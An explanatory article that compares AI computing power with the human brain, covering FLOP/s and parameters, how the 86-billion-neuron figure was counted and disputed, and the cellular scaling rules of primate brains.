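# Comparing AI with the human brain: neuron counts, primate brain scaling and the computing power needed to match a brain

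## What is compared when a computer is measured against a brain?

People have compared computers with the human brain for decades. They compare the number of cells in a brain, the number of connections between them, or a rough estimate of the work they do each second with the speed and size of a machine. AI forecasters use the comparison because no other physical system does everything a human mind does, and because the speed and price of chips follow trends they can extend, while the invention of clever programs does not. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil asked when computers would equal a brain. Later forecasters have used the brain to roughly estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine of human ability.

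### One signal, from cell to cell

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends electrical pulses along a fibre. All other cells in brain tissue are called nonneuronal cells. Most are glia, which support neurons and also exchange signals, and the rest are cells of blood vessels. The usual estimate for a human brain is 86 billion neurons and about as many nonneuronal cells.

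*How Neurons Communicate* (Zuckerman, 2019) describes the signal set off by a stubbed toe. Pulses travel along sensory neurons, and at the end of each neuron a chemical carries the message to the next. The steps are much the same inside the brain. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that collect incoming signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts below the outside, because pumps and channels in the membrane keep charged atoms at different concentrations on the two sides. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. If they raise it to a threshold, which the Queensland Brain Institute's *Action potentials and synapses* puts at around −50 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charge rushes in, and the voltage jumps and falls back in about a millisecond. The neuron sends this pulse, called a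 spike or action potential, only when the voltage reaches the threshold.

The spike travels down the axon to its endings, where calcium flows in and can cause small sacs to release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into a gap 20 to 40 nanometres wide. The neurotransmitter crosses the gap and attaches to receptors on the next neuron, opening channels in its membrane, which raises or lowers that neuron's voltage. The junction between the two neurons is called a synapse. Because the axon branches, one spike releases neurotransmitter at hundreds of synapses and reaches hundreds of other neurons, according to the Queensland Brain Institute.

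Some synapses affect the receiving neuron more strongly than others. Neuroscientists often summarise this expected effect as a single number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of the two neurons the synapse connects. These changes are a large part of how a brain learns.

This textbook account is incomplete. Neurons also release slower chemicals that drift to whole groups of cells, and some pairs of neurons pass current directly through pores. The brain also contains other cells, called glia. Kelly, in *Neurons and Glia*, describes astrocytes, which feed neurons and regulate the ions around them, and oligodendrocytes, which wrap axons in a fatty sheath. Other types fight infection or make the fluid that cushions the brain. Whether glia also compute is unsettled. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for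 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged the evidence fairly strong that they play some part in processing information, but left open how central that part is.

Anatomists usually break their figures down by region. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer layer of the two large hemispheres, and perception, language and planning all depend heavily on it. The cerebellum, a smaller and more tightly folded structure at the back of the head, is best known for coordinating movement. "The rest of the brain" means the brainstem and the structures deep between the hemispheres. Writers sometimes confuse figures for the cortex with figures for the whole brain.

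### FLOP, FLOP/s and parameters

Computers store most of the numbers they work with as floating-point numbers, which have significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed rather than total computation. A machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a year, which is about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, performs about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

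The exponent, the small raised number in a power of ten, is the number of zeros, so 10<sup>9</sup> is a billion and 10<sup>15</sup>, which some authors write as 1e15, is a million billion. Powers of ten are multiplied by adding their exponents, so 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>4</sup> synapses each have 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in total. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Most of the argument about brains and computers is about orders of magnitude, so the difference between 86 billion and 100 billion neurons hardly matters.

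An artificial neural network is a program built from simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called parameters, adds up the products and passes on a result. Using a parameter once takes roughly two FLOP, a multiplication and an addition. People often compare a parameter to the strength of a synapse. The two are loosely alike, but synapses keep changing while the brain is at work, whereas the parameters of an ordinary network stay fixed after training.

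Engineers train a network by running it on a great many examples and adjusting its parameters a little after each batch, until the outputs are good enough. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about 5 million games during its training. Running the finished model takes far less compute. ResNet-152, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, needed about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to classify one picture and about 10<sup>19</sup> to train, a billion times more. The distinction has become more important since then. Running compute is measured as a rate, in FLOP/s, and training compute as a total, in FLOP, so a figure for the brain in FLOP/s can be compared directly with running compute but only indirectly with training compute.

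FLOP/s also doesn't measure whether a computer can store its data and move it around quickly enough. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation in the 2000s, he could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) finds that for brains of mammalian size, the main hardware bottlenecks are now memory and the links between chips, and no longer raw processing power. Carlsmith assumes that everything other than FLOP/s is in adequate supply. That is a reasonable way to isolate one quantity, but it means that nobody can tell from a FLOP/s figure alone which actual machine would be sufficient.

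*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that brains do no floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for a brain depends on how its activity is converted into FLOPs. One could count one FLOP each time a neuron could fire, or one each time a connection could. Because each neuron has a thousand or more connections, the second count is at least a thousand times higher.

### Four different questions

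"How much computation does a brain do?" has no canonical answer, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which uses the brain only as a deliberately rough unit. Part of the trouble is that the phrase covers at least four questions:

- How many parts does a brain have?
- What would it take to simulate a brain?
- How much computing would be enough to match what a brain can do?
- What is the least computing that could match it?

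Counting neurons or synapses describes a brain's anatomy but doesn't show what each part contributes. This is true even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986, yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues described models that reproduce particular worm behaviours, but these are still far from simulating the whole worm.

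Better access to the brain's parts might not be enough to explain how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard neuroscience methods to study a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and alter any part of the chip. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information, which engineers already understand fully.

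The computing power a simulation needs depends on how much detail it includes. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimate that a model that treats neurons in populations needs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules about 10<sup>43</sup>. Nobody thinks the second is necessary, but Zanichelli and colleagues call the question of which biological details a faithful model needs central and unresolved. They reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its inner workings, and use "simulation" for one that reproduces the outputs by any means. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Max Schons, who led their project, calls large language models brain simulators "in a sense". In the list above, simulating a brain has the more everyday meaning of modelling the cells themselves at some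 chosen level of detail.

Matching a brain is a different aim, and it doesn't depend on how the machine works inside. Carlsmith defines a task as a relation between inputs and outputs. One of his examples is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, produce code that solves it. A machine that does this by any method has matched the brain on that task. The definition deliberately leaves out consciousness and personal identity, but matching does require good performance across the whole range of inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It could match the brain on the narrow task of writing convincingly in the diarist's style. It would fail on a slightly wider task, because if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up.

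Carlsmith uses an analogy to distinguish computing power that is enough to match a brain from the least that would do. Suppose a builder wants to bridge a river with bricks and knows of one existing bridge. If that bridge is brick, she can count its bricks and conclude that, say, 100,000 are enough, though a better design might use far fewer. If it is steel, which is the case that resembles the brain, she must first work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel. Asking which number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel bridge makes little sense until she says what she wants to know.

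The logic fits in one line. Let *F*<sub>sim</sub>(*d*) be the FLOP/s needed to run a simulation at level of detail *d*, and *F*<sub>min</sub> the least that could perform all the brain's tasks. Then

$$F_{\min} \le F_{\text{sim}}(d),$$

provided that the simulation really does perform as well as a brain. If *d* leaves out something essential, the simulation is cheap and the inequality tells us nothing. If *d* includes far too much, the inequality holds but the bound is useless. Computers themselves illustrate this: to simulate a modern graphics chip transistor by transistor takes many more operations than the chip itself performs. And nothing in the inequality gives a lower bound. A pocket calculator beats any human at long division with a minute amount of computing, so for some tasks the brain's way is plainly wasteful. For others it may not be. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith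 consulted, expected the brain to perform at least some tasks in a nearly optimal way while using most of its resources. If he is right, then the least and the sufficient lie close together for the full set of tasks, because the hardest task sets the requirement. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

These distinctions can get lost when one paper reuses another's estimate. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the hardest tasks to automate need about as much computing as a human brain. It takes Carlsmith's central figure as an estimate of what the brain "does", multiplies it by 10 to 100, reasoning that brains are highly efficient, and treats the result as the minimum computing needed to run such tasks. But Carlsmith was estimating how much computing would probably be enough, and he explicitly declined to name either a minimum or an equivalent. The slip may not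 change *GATE*'s results much, since the model allows for a hundredfold error in either direction. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* describes the same figure more carefully, as the FLOP/s needed to reproduce brain-like competence in a brain-like way.

### Hardware does not supply the software

Even if a certain number of FLOP/s were shown to be enough to match a human brain, a laboratory with a machine that fast would still need suitable software, which includes the parameters of a trained network as well as handwritten code. Knowing how many FLOP/s are enough would establish only that such software could exist, not how to find it. Carlsmith thought in 2020 that computers with enough FLOP/s probably existed already, but that this still left the date of human-level AI very uncertain.

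Training is the usual way to get the software. It uses computing power and data to set parameters that nobody would know how to write down directly. This is why forecasters moved from asking when people could afford a brain-sized computer to asking when they could afford to train a brain-sized model. The cost of training compute reflects part of the difficulty of getting the software, but someone still has to know what kind of training produces what kind of ability.

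The brain does not divide neatly into hardware and software. A synapse transmits signals, and its strength also stores part of what the animal has learned, so a count of synapses covers both wiring and storage. For estimating when AI will arrive, Carlsmith preferred a fifth quantity not listed above, the FLOP/s that the first human-built systems to match the brain will use. That depends on what engineers manage to find, and anatomy provides only indirect evidence of it.

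## How many cells does a human brain have, and how were they counted?

An estimate of the brain's computing power that starts from anatomy needs a cell count. In 2009, a team in Brazil counted the cells in a whole human brain and found somewhat fewer than 100 billion neurons and fewer than 100 billion glia. For about half a century before that, the usual answer was 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glia, but neither figure came from a count of a whole human brain.

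### Round numbers with no source

Roberto Lent, a neuroscientist in Rio de Janeiro, titled his textbook *One Hundred Billion Neurons*. After it came out, around 2000, a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory asked him what the evidence for the title was. Lent recounts in IBE-UNESCO's *How many neurons do we have and why does this matter* that he and his colleagues searched the literature and found the number everywhere, but no sound experiment behind it. He then added a question mark to the title for the second edition.

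His colleague Suzana Herculano-Houzel came to the same doubt while surveying what the public believed about the brain, using 95 statements that people marked right or wrong. According to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, almost 60% of the 2,200 people she interviewed believed the myth that we use only a tenth of our brains. In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* she recalls wondering whether the myth came from textbooks, since their ratio of ten glia to every neuron would make neurons roughly a tenth of the cells. She asked prominent neuroscientists whose count this was, but found no original study.

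The mathematician Alain Goriely traces the estimated number of neurons in the human brain from 3 billion in 1895 to a trillion in 1981 and then to 100 billion around 1991. Researchers had actually counted neurons only in parts of the brain. *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain* (Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2009), the paper that replaced the old figures, lists earlier estimates of 3 to 26 billion neurons for the cerebral cortex, and two for the cerebellum, 70 and 101 billion. Together these gave a total of about 75 to 125 billion, plus an unknown number in the brainstem and deep structures, so 100 billion was a fair guess.

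The ten-to-one ratio of glia to neurons had less evidence behind it. The Psychologist reports that the anatomist Christopher von Bartheld traces it to studies from the 1960s, and that many editions of Eric Kandel's *Principles of Neural Science*, the field's standard textbook, then repeated it. But in *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells*, von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel (2016) reviewed 150 years of cell counting and found that the evidence from tissue slices had always supported about one glial cell per neuron, with a total of 40 to 130 billion glia.

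Earlier counts already gave reason to doubt that the human brain has ten glia for every neuron. One study had found 17 glia per neuron in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, but other teams had counted no more than 39 billion glia in the cortex and fewer than 4 billion in the cerebellum. Azevedo and colleagues point out that a ten-to-one ratio for the whole brain would require nearly a trillion glia in the remaining regions. In the brains they studied, those regions weighed about 118 grams, and they found 7.7 billion nonneuronal cells there.

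### Why slices do not suit a whole brain

The traditional way to count cells is to cut tissue into thin slices, stain them and look through a microscope. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) describes older versions of this method as biased and often very slow. In the modern version, stereology, the researcher carefully samples a structure by placing small virtual boxes of known size at regular positions through it, counts the cells in each box, works out their average density and multiplies it by the structure's volume. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, a study that counts cortical cells directly in three dimensions, describes stereology as the widely accepted gold standard.

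Multiplying the cell density in a sample by the volume of the tissue is reliable only where the tissue is much the same throughout. Herculano-Houzel and Lent (2005) therefore wrote in *Isotropic Fractionator* that stereology must be limited to well-defined, uniform structures and does not apply to a whole brain. Later counts show that the brain is far from uniform. Dividing Azevedo and colleagues' neuron numbers by the weight of each region gives about 450 million neurons per gram in the cerebellum, 13 million in the cortex with its white matter (the bundles of fibres underneath), and 6 million in the rest, a more than seventyfold difference between the densest and sparsest regions. Each region also contains layers and clusters, so someone counting cells in slices would have to map all of these areas separately and measure the volume of each.

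Another old method, which doesn't use slices, is to measure all the DNA in a piece of tissue and divide by the amount in one nucleus. It fails if any DNA is lost, and it can't distinguish neurons from other cells. Ben Barres of Stanford, who was writing the glia sections for a new edition of Kandel's textbook, also relied on DNA for his high estimate of the number of glia. He agreed in Scientific American's *Know Your Neurons* that nobody had rigorously determined the ratio of glia to neurons. But calculations about DNA levels in the developing brain had convinced him that glia make up at least 80% of the cells, or at least four for every neuron.

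### The isotropic fractionator, step by step

Herculano-Houzel and Lent removed the unevenness by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. Their method is called the isotropic fractionator ("isotropic" means the same in every direction). Biologists had counted nuclei in ground-up tissue as early as the 1950s, but Herculano-Houzel and Lent improved the procedure and added a way to pick out the neurons. The method rests on one anatomical assumption, that every cell has exactly one nucleus, so the number of nuclei equals the number of cells.

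Azevedo and colleagues studied human brains from a brain bank in São Paulo. Pathologists removed each brain within 24 hours of death, and the team immediately fixed it, which hardens tissue by linking its proteins together. They ran four litres of dilute paraformaldehyde through its arteries, then left it in the same liquid for another 36 hours. The nuclei had to be tough enough to survive grinding, but more than 48 hours of fixing would have kept the antibody used later from binding to its target.

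The team then stripped off the membranes and large blood vessels, split each brain down the middle, and cut away the cerebellum. They sliced each half into sections a centimetre thick and separated the cortex, with its white matter, from the deeper structures. In three of the four brains, they also used a scalpel to cut the cortex's grey matter, which contains its neurons, away from the white matter in one hemisphere. They left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because it had been cut at different levels during the autopsies.

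Each piece then went into a glass grinder with a salt solution containing detergent. The detergent breaks up the cells' outer membranes but leaves the nuclei whole, and hard shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so every drop has the same concentration of nuclei. Shrinkage during fixing doesn't affect the count, because the calculation uses the volume of the liquid, which the researcher measures directly.

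To see the nuclei, the team added DAPI, a dye that sticks to DNA and glows under ultraviolet light. They put a little of the suspension in a hemocytometer, a glass chamber of known depth with a ruled grid, and counted the glowing nuclei under a microscope. They then multiplied the number of nuclei per millilitre by the volume of the suspension to get the total number of cells in the piece.

To find the share of neurons, they left another sample overnight with an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons and of no glia. A second antibody carrying a fluorescent dye made the first one visible. The team examined at least 500 nuclei from each sample and recorded the fraction that were labelled. They counted the labelled nuclei as neurons and subtracted them from the total to get the number of nonneuronal cells. The work took four to six weeks per brain.

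The calculation is easier to follow with numbers, which are invented here. Suppose a piece of cortex ends up as 200 millilitres of suspension. A researcher counts four samples of 100 nanolitres each and finds 148, 155, 161 and 136 nuclei. (These are realistic amounts: in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, the researchers counted four samples of 40 or 100 nanolitres, with 60 to 300 nuclei in each.) The average is 150. A millilitre holds 10,000 times as much as one sample, so

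$$150 \times 10{,}000 \times 200 = 300 \text{ million cells}.$$

If 200 of the 500 nuclei she then checks carry the NeuN label, 40% are neurons. The piece therefore contains 120 million neurons and 180 million other cells.

Counting only 600 of the 300 million nuclei in a piece of brain introduces little random error. The count varies by about √600, or 4%, and a neuron share of 40% measured on 500 nuclei varies by about 5.5% of its value. Together these give an error of roughly 7% in the number of neurons in that piece, and such errors largely cancel over the many pieces of a whole brain. But if some nuclei burst in every grinding, or the antibody regularly fails on some kinds of neuron, the total for the brain will be too low however many samples the researcher takes.

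In rats, Herculano-Houzel and Lent found that the method's totals differed by less than 10% from animal to animal. *All brains are made of this*, a later comparison of 27 species, cites two studies in which the method gave results similar to those of stereology. However, grinding the tissue destroys all record of where each cell lay in the piece, so the method provides no information about the layers of the cortex.

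### Neurons that NeuN misses

The antibody does not label every neuron, and the method counts the neurons it misses as nonneuronal cells. It is known to miss Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellar cortex; mitral cells of the olfactory bulb, which pass on signals about smell; and neurons of the dentate nucleus and the inferior olive, two clusters that work with the cerebellum. In gerbils, though not in rats, it also misses neurons in part of the substantia nigra, a structure in the midbrain. Azevedo and colleagues say there may be other exceptions not yet identified.

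They argue that the loss is negligible, and for the cerebellum this is convincing, because the unlabelled types are few beside tens of billions of tiny granule cells. For the brainstem and deep structures they offer a worst case. Even if every cell there were a neuron without NeuN, those cells would make up only 5% of all the cells in the brain. Measured against the neurons alone the same worst case looks larger, since it would raise the total from 86 to about 94 billion. But it is also absurd, because much of this tissue consists of fibre tracts wrapped by glia. (The paper includes the inferior olive among the structures it counted. That is odd, since the inferior olive lies in the medulla, which the team had left out.)

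### What the four brains contained

The brains came from four men, aged 50, 51, 54 and 71, who had died of causes unrelated to the nervous system. Interviews with their relatives gave no sign of cognitive impairment. On average, a brain weighed 1,509 grams and contained 86.1 ± 8.1 billion neurons and 84.6 ± 9.8 billion nonneuronal cells, about 171 billion cells in all. The ± figures are standard deviations, which measure how much the four brains differed.

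| Region | Mass (g) | Neurons (billions) | Nonneuronal cells (billions) | Nonneuronal cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with white matter | 1,233 | 16.3 ± 2.2 | 60.8 ± 7.0 | 3.76 |
| Cerebellum | 154 | 69.0 ± 6.7 | 16.0 ± 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Rest of the brain, without the medulla | 118 | 0.69 | 7.7 ± 1.5 | 11.35 |
| Whole brain | 1,509 | 86.1 ± 8.1 | 84.6 ± 9.8 | 0.99 |

The ratios in the last column are the paper's own, and they differ slightly from what one gets by dividing the averages.

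A brain region's weight is a poor guide to how many neurons it has. The cortex accounts for 82% of the brain's mass but 19% of its neurons, while the cerebellum accounts for 10% of the mass and 80% of the neurons. This contradicted the common belief that most of the neurons are in the cortex. Lent quotes a paper on intelligence, published the same year, that put the cortex's share at two-thirds. An estimate based on all the brain's neurons therefore counts mostly those in the cerebellum, and one based on the cortex alone starts from 16 billion.

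The whole brain has 0.99 nonneuronal cells per neuron, but no single part of it has that ratio. The cerebellum has about one nonneuronal cell for every four neurons, while the brainstem and deep structures have more than eleven for every neuron. The cortex has 3.76 per neuron including the white matter, which holds about 70% of the cortex's nonneuronal cells, and 1.48 in the grey matter alone. An independent team using brain slices had found between 1.2 and 1.6 in the grey matter, which is good support for the new method. The whole-brain ratio is close to one because the cerebellum has so many neurons that they happen to balance the surplus of other cells elsewhere.

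The cerebellum has many glia despite its low ratio of glia to neurons. It has about 100 million nonneuronal cells per gram, compared with roughly 50 million in the cortex and 65 million in the rest of the brain. That is a twofold difference, while the density of neurons differs more than seventyfold. Azevedo and colleagues suggest that this is because neurons form first during development, and the cells that give rise to glia then divide until they have filled the available space. Glia are fairly constant in size, so a given volume holds about the same number of them whether it contains many small neurons or a few large ones. On this view, the ratio mostly reflects the size of the neurons.

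Some of the 84.6 billion nonneuronal cells belong to blood vessels, so there must be fewer glia than that, and fewer glia than neurons. This rules out the figure of a trillion glia. An earlier count from brain slices found fewer than 4 billion glia in the cerebellum, whereas the new count found 16 billion nonneuronal cells there. The paper doesn't discuss this disagreement. Blood vessels might account for some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

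### How much can four brains show?

In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (*Brain*, 2024), Goriely accepts the counting method for the sake of argument but challenges the statistics. The 2009 paper doesn't give the four individual totals, but it gives their mean, their standard deviation, the lowest (78.82 billion) and the highest (95.40 billion). The mean gives the sum of the other two totals and the standard deviation gives the difference between them, so they work out to 79.72 and 90.30 billion.

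He then asks how well the average of these four pins down the average for all men. The usual tool is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a procedure that captures the true average in 95 samples out of 100, assuming the population follows a bell curve. With sample mean *m*, standard deviation *s* and *n* brains, it is

$$m \pm t^{*}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = 86.06 \pm 3.182 \times \frac{8.12}{\sqrt{4}} = 86.06 \pm 12.92,$$

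or 73.1 to 99.0 billion. The multiplier *t*\* would be 1.96 for a large sample, and the range would then be 78 to 94. It rises to 3.182 because four brains give only a rough idea of the standard deviation itself. So the old figure of 100 billion, which the 2009 paper set out to correct, lies just outside the interval.

This interval is for the average across men, and an individual man's count can fall well outside it. Under the same assumptions, the corresponding range for a fifth brain from the same population is 57 to 115 billion neurons.

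Azevedo and colleagues explain in their 2009 methods that they included the 71-year-old because his brain had a similar number of cells to the others and slightly more neurons. Choosing a case because its result fits makes a sample look more consistent than it is. If his was the brain with 95.4 billion neurons, the three men in their fifties average 83 billion.

Goriely's second argument is stronger. He could find only one other count of all the neurons in human brains, which Lent's group made with the same method and published in 2013. It included five women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment, who were the comparison group in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Lent gave him the data: 62.1, 63.3, 67.3, 72.0 and 72.1 billion neurons. The average is 67.3 billion, with a 95% interval of 61.5 to 73.1 billion. The woman with the most neurons had nearly 7 billion fewer than the man with the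 fewest. The men's and women's averages differ by about four times the standard error of that difference, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

What else might explain it? Goriely considers several possibilities and finds none of them satisfying.

- *Brain size.* The women's brains weighed 1,291 grams on average. Scaling their count up in proportion to the men's 1,509 grams gives 78.6 billion, which would close more than half the gap. But among the five women the lightest brain, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. The men's individual weights are unpublished, though there is a hint in the averages: their brains varied by about 20% in mass and only 9% in neurons, which is not what strict proportion would produce.
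- *Age.* Goriely cites evidence that the cortex loses very few neurons in normal ageing. Lent, writing for IBE-UNESCO, puts the decline in the brain's cells at about 10% between the ages of 50 and 90. The women were roughly twenty years older than the men, so this might explain 5 points of a gap of 22%.
- *Sex.* There is no evidence that men's and women's brains of equal weight differ systematically in their total number of neurons. Particular regions do differ, and in both directions. Lent reports that women have almost 50% more neurons in the olfactory bulb, and men 34% more in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory.
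- *Procedure.* Dissectors may cut along slightly different borders, and the time since death or the loss of water may vary. An error of this kind could shift every brain in one study and none in the other.

*How to count cells* (2015), a comparison of counting methods that Herculano-Houzel and von Bartheld wrote with two colleagues, suggests that natural variation between people may account for differences of 25% or more. Goriely also rejects this explanation. If people vary that much, he argues, the variation should have appeared within each study too. The highest and lowest men differ by 19% of their average, and the women by 15%.

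He concludes that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has, and that the most one can say is that experiments on nine brains have found between 62 and 94 billion. The upper figure appears to be a mistake, since it is 95.4 billion in both his own reconstructed data and the 2009 paper.

### The replies, and later counts

Two of the scientists involved in the counting replied in *Brain*. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stands by the figure. He responds to complaints about sample size and method by stressing how hard it is to study brains after death, and how much depends on markers that are found in every cell of one type and in no other type. He also recommends caution in using such estimates. The difficulty of the work justifies using only four brains, but it doesn't narrow the interval, and "around 86 billion" has to be read very loosely to include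 his own laboratory's counts for women.

Von Bartheld emphasised biological variation. According to the blog post *86 Billion Neurons in the Human Brain Explain Our Human Nature* (2026), his letter argues that it would be absurd to claim that every human brain has exactly 86 billion neurons, but reasonable to look for rough estimates and ranges. The post adds that sex, age, brain mass and life history affect the number, and that people with Down syndrome, for instance, may have 40% fewer neurons. It also suggests that some of the five women were born during the Second World War or shortly after and went hungry as children. This is barely possible, because a woman who had died aged 71 or more by 2013 was born in 1942 at the latest, and most of the five must have been born before the war.

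Goriely and von Bartheld agree more than their titles suggest, since both accept that the number is rough. They differ over how to interpret the gap between the two studies. Variation between individuals can explain why one man has 79 billion neurons and another 95 billion. It less easily explains why all five women have fewer neurons than all four men, unless neuron counts vary with something that differs between the groups, which differ in sex, age and brain weight. The average for the nine brains is 76 billion, but this is not a good replacement for the 86 billion figure. A better answer would require the same people to count neurons in men and women of similar ages and brain weights.

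Later studies have not supplied it, because they cover only parts of the brain. *Microstructural alterations of human medial temporal lobe in dementia* applies the isotropic fractionator to the left medial temporal lobe only, and compares the counts with brain scans. The three-dimensional counts in human temporal cortex keep the information about layers that grinding destroys, but they cover small samples of tissue. *Inter-individual variation of cellular and gene-expression properties of the human striatum* adds to the evidence that people differ in more than their total cell counts. It finds that certain kinds of variation between donors recur in specific patterns in the striatum, a structure deep in the hemispheres.

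The difference between 67 and 86 billion neurons hardly matters for estimates of computing power, and Goriely concedes that most papers quote the figure in their first paragraph and never use it again. He worries more about the scaling laws that do use it, which relate neuron numbers to size across species. These laws depend on similarly small samples for every animal, and he can only hope that the errors affect all species in the same way.

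## Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Azevedo and colleagues counted the cells in four human brains mainly to compare them with the brains of other primates. They concluded, in the words of their title, that the human brain is "an isometrically scaled-up primate brain". They meant that a monkey's brain enlarged to human size, with its cells packed as densely as before, would have about as many cells as a human brain. The claim depends on the scaling laws that worry Goriely, and it contradicts an older belief that the human brain is an exception among mammals.

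### One power law for primates, another for rodents

A cellular scaling rule is a power law that relates the mass of a brain, *M*, to its number of neurons, *N*, across the species of one group:

$$M = a\,N^{b}$$

The constant *a* sets the overall level, and the exponent *b* describes how mass grows as neurons are added. If *b* is 1, mass grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so the amount of tissue per neuron is the same in large and small brains. This is called isometric scaling. If *b* is greater than 1, larger brains need more tissue per neuron. Researchers find *b* by plotting one point per species on a graph with powers of ten along both axes, where a power law appears as a straight line and *b* is related to its slope.

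Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, gives whole-brain exponents of 1.056 for primates and 1.550 for rodents. The difference looks small, but multiplying the neurons by ten multiplies the mass by ten to the power *b*:

$$10^{1.056} \approx 11.4 \qquad\qquad 10^{1.550} \approx 35.5$$

A tenfold increase in neurons makes a primate brain about 11 times heavier and a rodent brain about 35 times heavier. Brain mass per neuron therefore rises by only 14% in the primate, but to about three and a half times its original value in the rodent. The same review lists scaling exponents for the separate parts of the brain, and for insectivores such as moles and shrews.

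| Mass against number of neurons | Rodents | Insectivores | Primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 1.550 | 1.016 | 1.056 |
| Cerebral cortex | 1.744 | 1.520 | 1.077 |
| Cerebellum | 1.372 | 1.028 | 0.990 |
| Rest of the brain | 1.153 | 0.926 | 1.013 |

Insectivore brains as a whole also grow isometrically, but of these three groups, only primates have a cortex that grows in near proportion to its number of neurons.

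Herculano-Houzel attributes the rodent exponent to neurons getting larger as rodent brains do. Nonneuronal cells are about equally dense in small and large brains, so if a larger brain has fewer neurons per gram, its neurons must be bigger, counting their dendrites, axons and synapses as well as their cell bodies. The capybara, a rodent, has fewer neurons than the capuchin monkey despite having a heavier brain (1.6 billion in 75 grams, compared with 3.7 billion in 52 grams). By the rodent rule, a brain as heavy as a human one would have about 12 billion neurons, and one with 86 billion would weigh 35 kilograms, about four times as much as the heaviest brain known.

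Her group expected every order of mammals to have its own rule until later counts in hoofed animals and in the group that includes elephants. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), some groups share neuronal rules, probably inherited from early placental mammals, while others acquired distinctive rules later. The rule for nonneuronal cells seems to have changed much less. Kazu, Maldonado and colleagues found in *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* (2014) that hoofed animals share it with every group counted before them, although some of these lineages separated about 95 million years ago.

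### Which primates the rule came from

The primate rule goes back to *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains*, by Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2007). They used the isotropic fractionator to count brain cells in six primate species: the common marmoset, galago (bushbaby), owl monkey, squirrel monkey, capuchin monkey and rhesus macaque. They also counted cells in the tree shrew, which belongs to a closely related order (BioNumbers, *Cellular composition of primate brains*).

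From these animals the team predicted that a primate brain with 100 billion neurons would weigh 1.45 kilograms and belong to a body of 73 kilograms. Under the rodent rule, a brain with the same number of neurons would weigh more than 45 kilograms and belong to a body of 109 tons. The team made these predictions before it had counted the neurons in a human brain, which makes the later agreement more impressive than if it had fitted the rule afterwards.

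Six species are still very few, and they are not independent evidence, because four of them (the marmoset and the owl, squirrel and capuchin monkeys) belong to a single branch of South and Central American monkeys. None of the six is an ape, and the largest brain is the macaque's, at 70 to 80 grams. The human prediction extends the line to a brain about twenty times heavier than that, which magnifies small errors. If the line is right at the macaque but the true exponent is 0.05 higher or lower than 1.056, the predicted number of human neurons changes by 12 to 15%. The team's own predictions differ by nearly as much. The line used for its 2009 comparison gives about 90 billion neurons for a 1.45-kilogram brain, while the 2007 prediction was 100 billion.

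*Cellular Scaling Rules for the Brains of an Extended Number of Primate Species* (Gabi, Collins and colleagues, 2010) added five species to the original six. Herculano-Houzel reports that the same relationships hold for those six, the new five, and all eleven together.

### Expected and observed numbers

Azevedo and colleagues put the human masses into the primate rule and compared the results with their counts. Cell numbers are in billions.

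| | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole brain, 1,508 g** | | | |
| Neurons | 93.8 | 86.1 | −8.3% |
| Nonneuronal cells | 113.2 | 84.6 | −25.2% |
| **Cerebral cortex, 1,233 g** | | | |
| Neurons | 22.4 | 16.3 | −26.9% |
| Nonneuronal cells | 99.0 | 60.8 | −38.6% |
| **Cerebellum, 154 g** | | | |
| Neurons | 77.9 | 69.0 | −11.4% |
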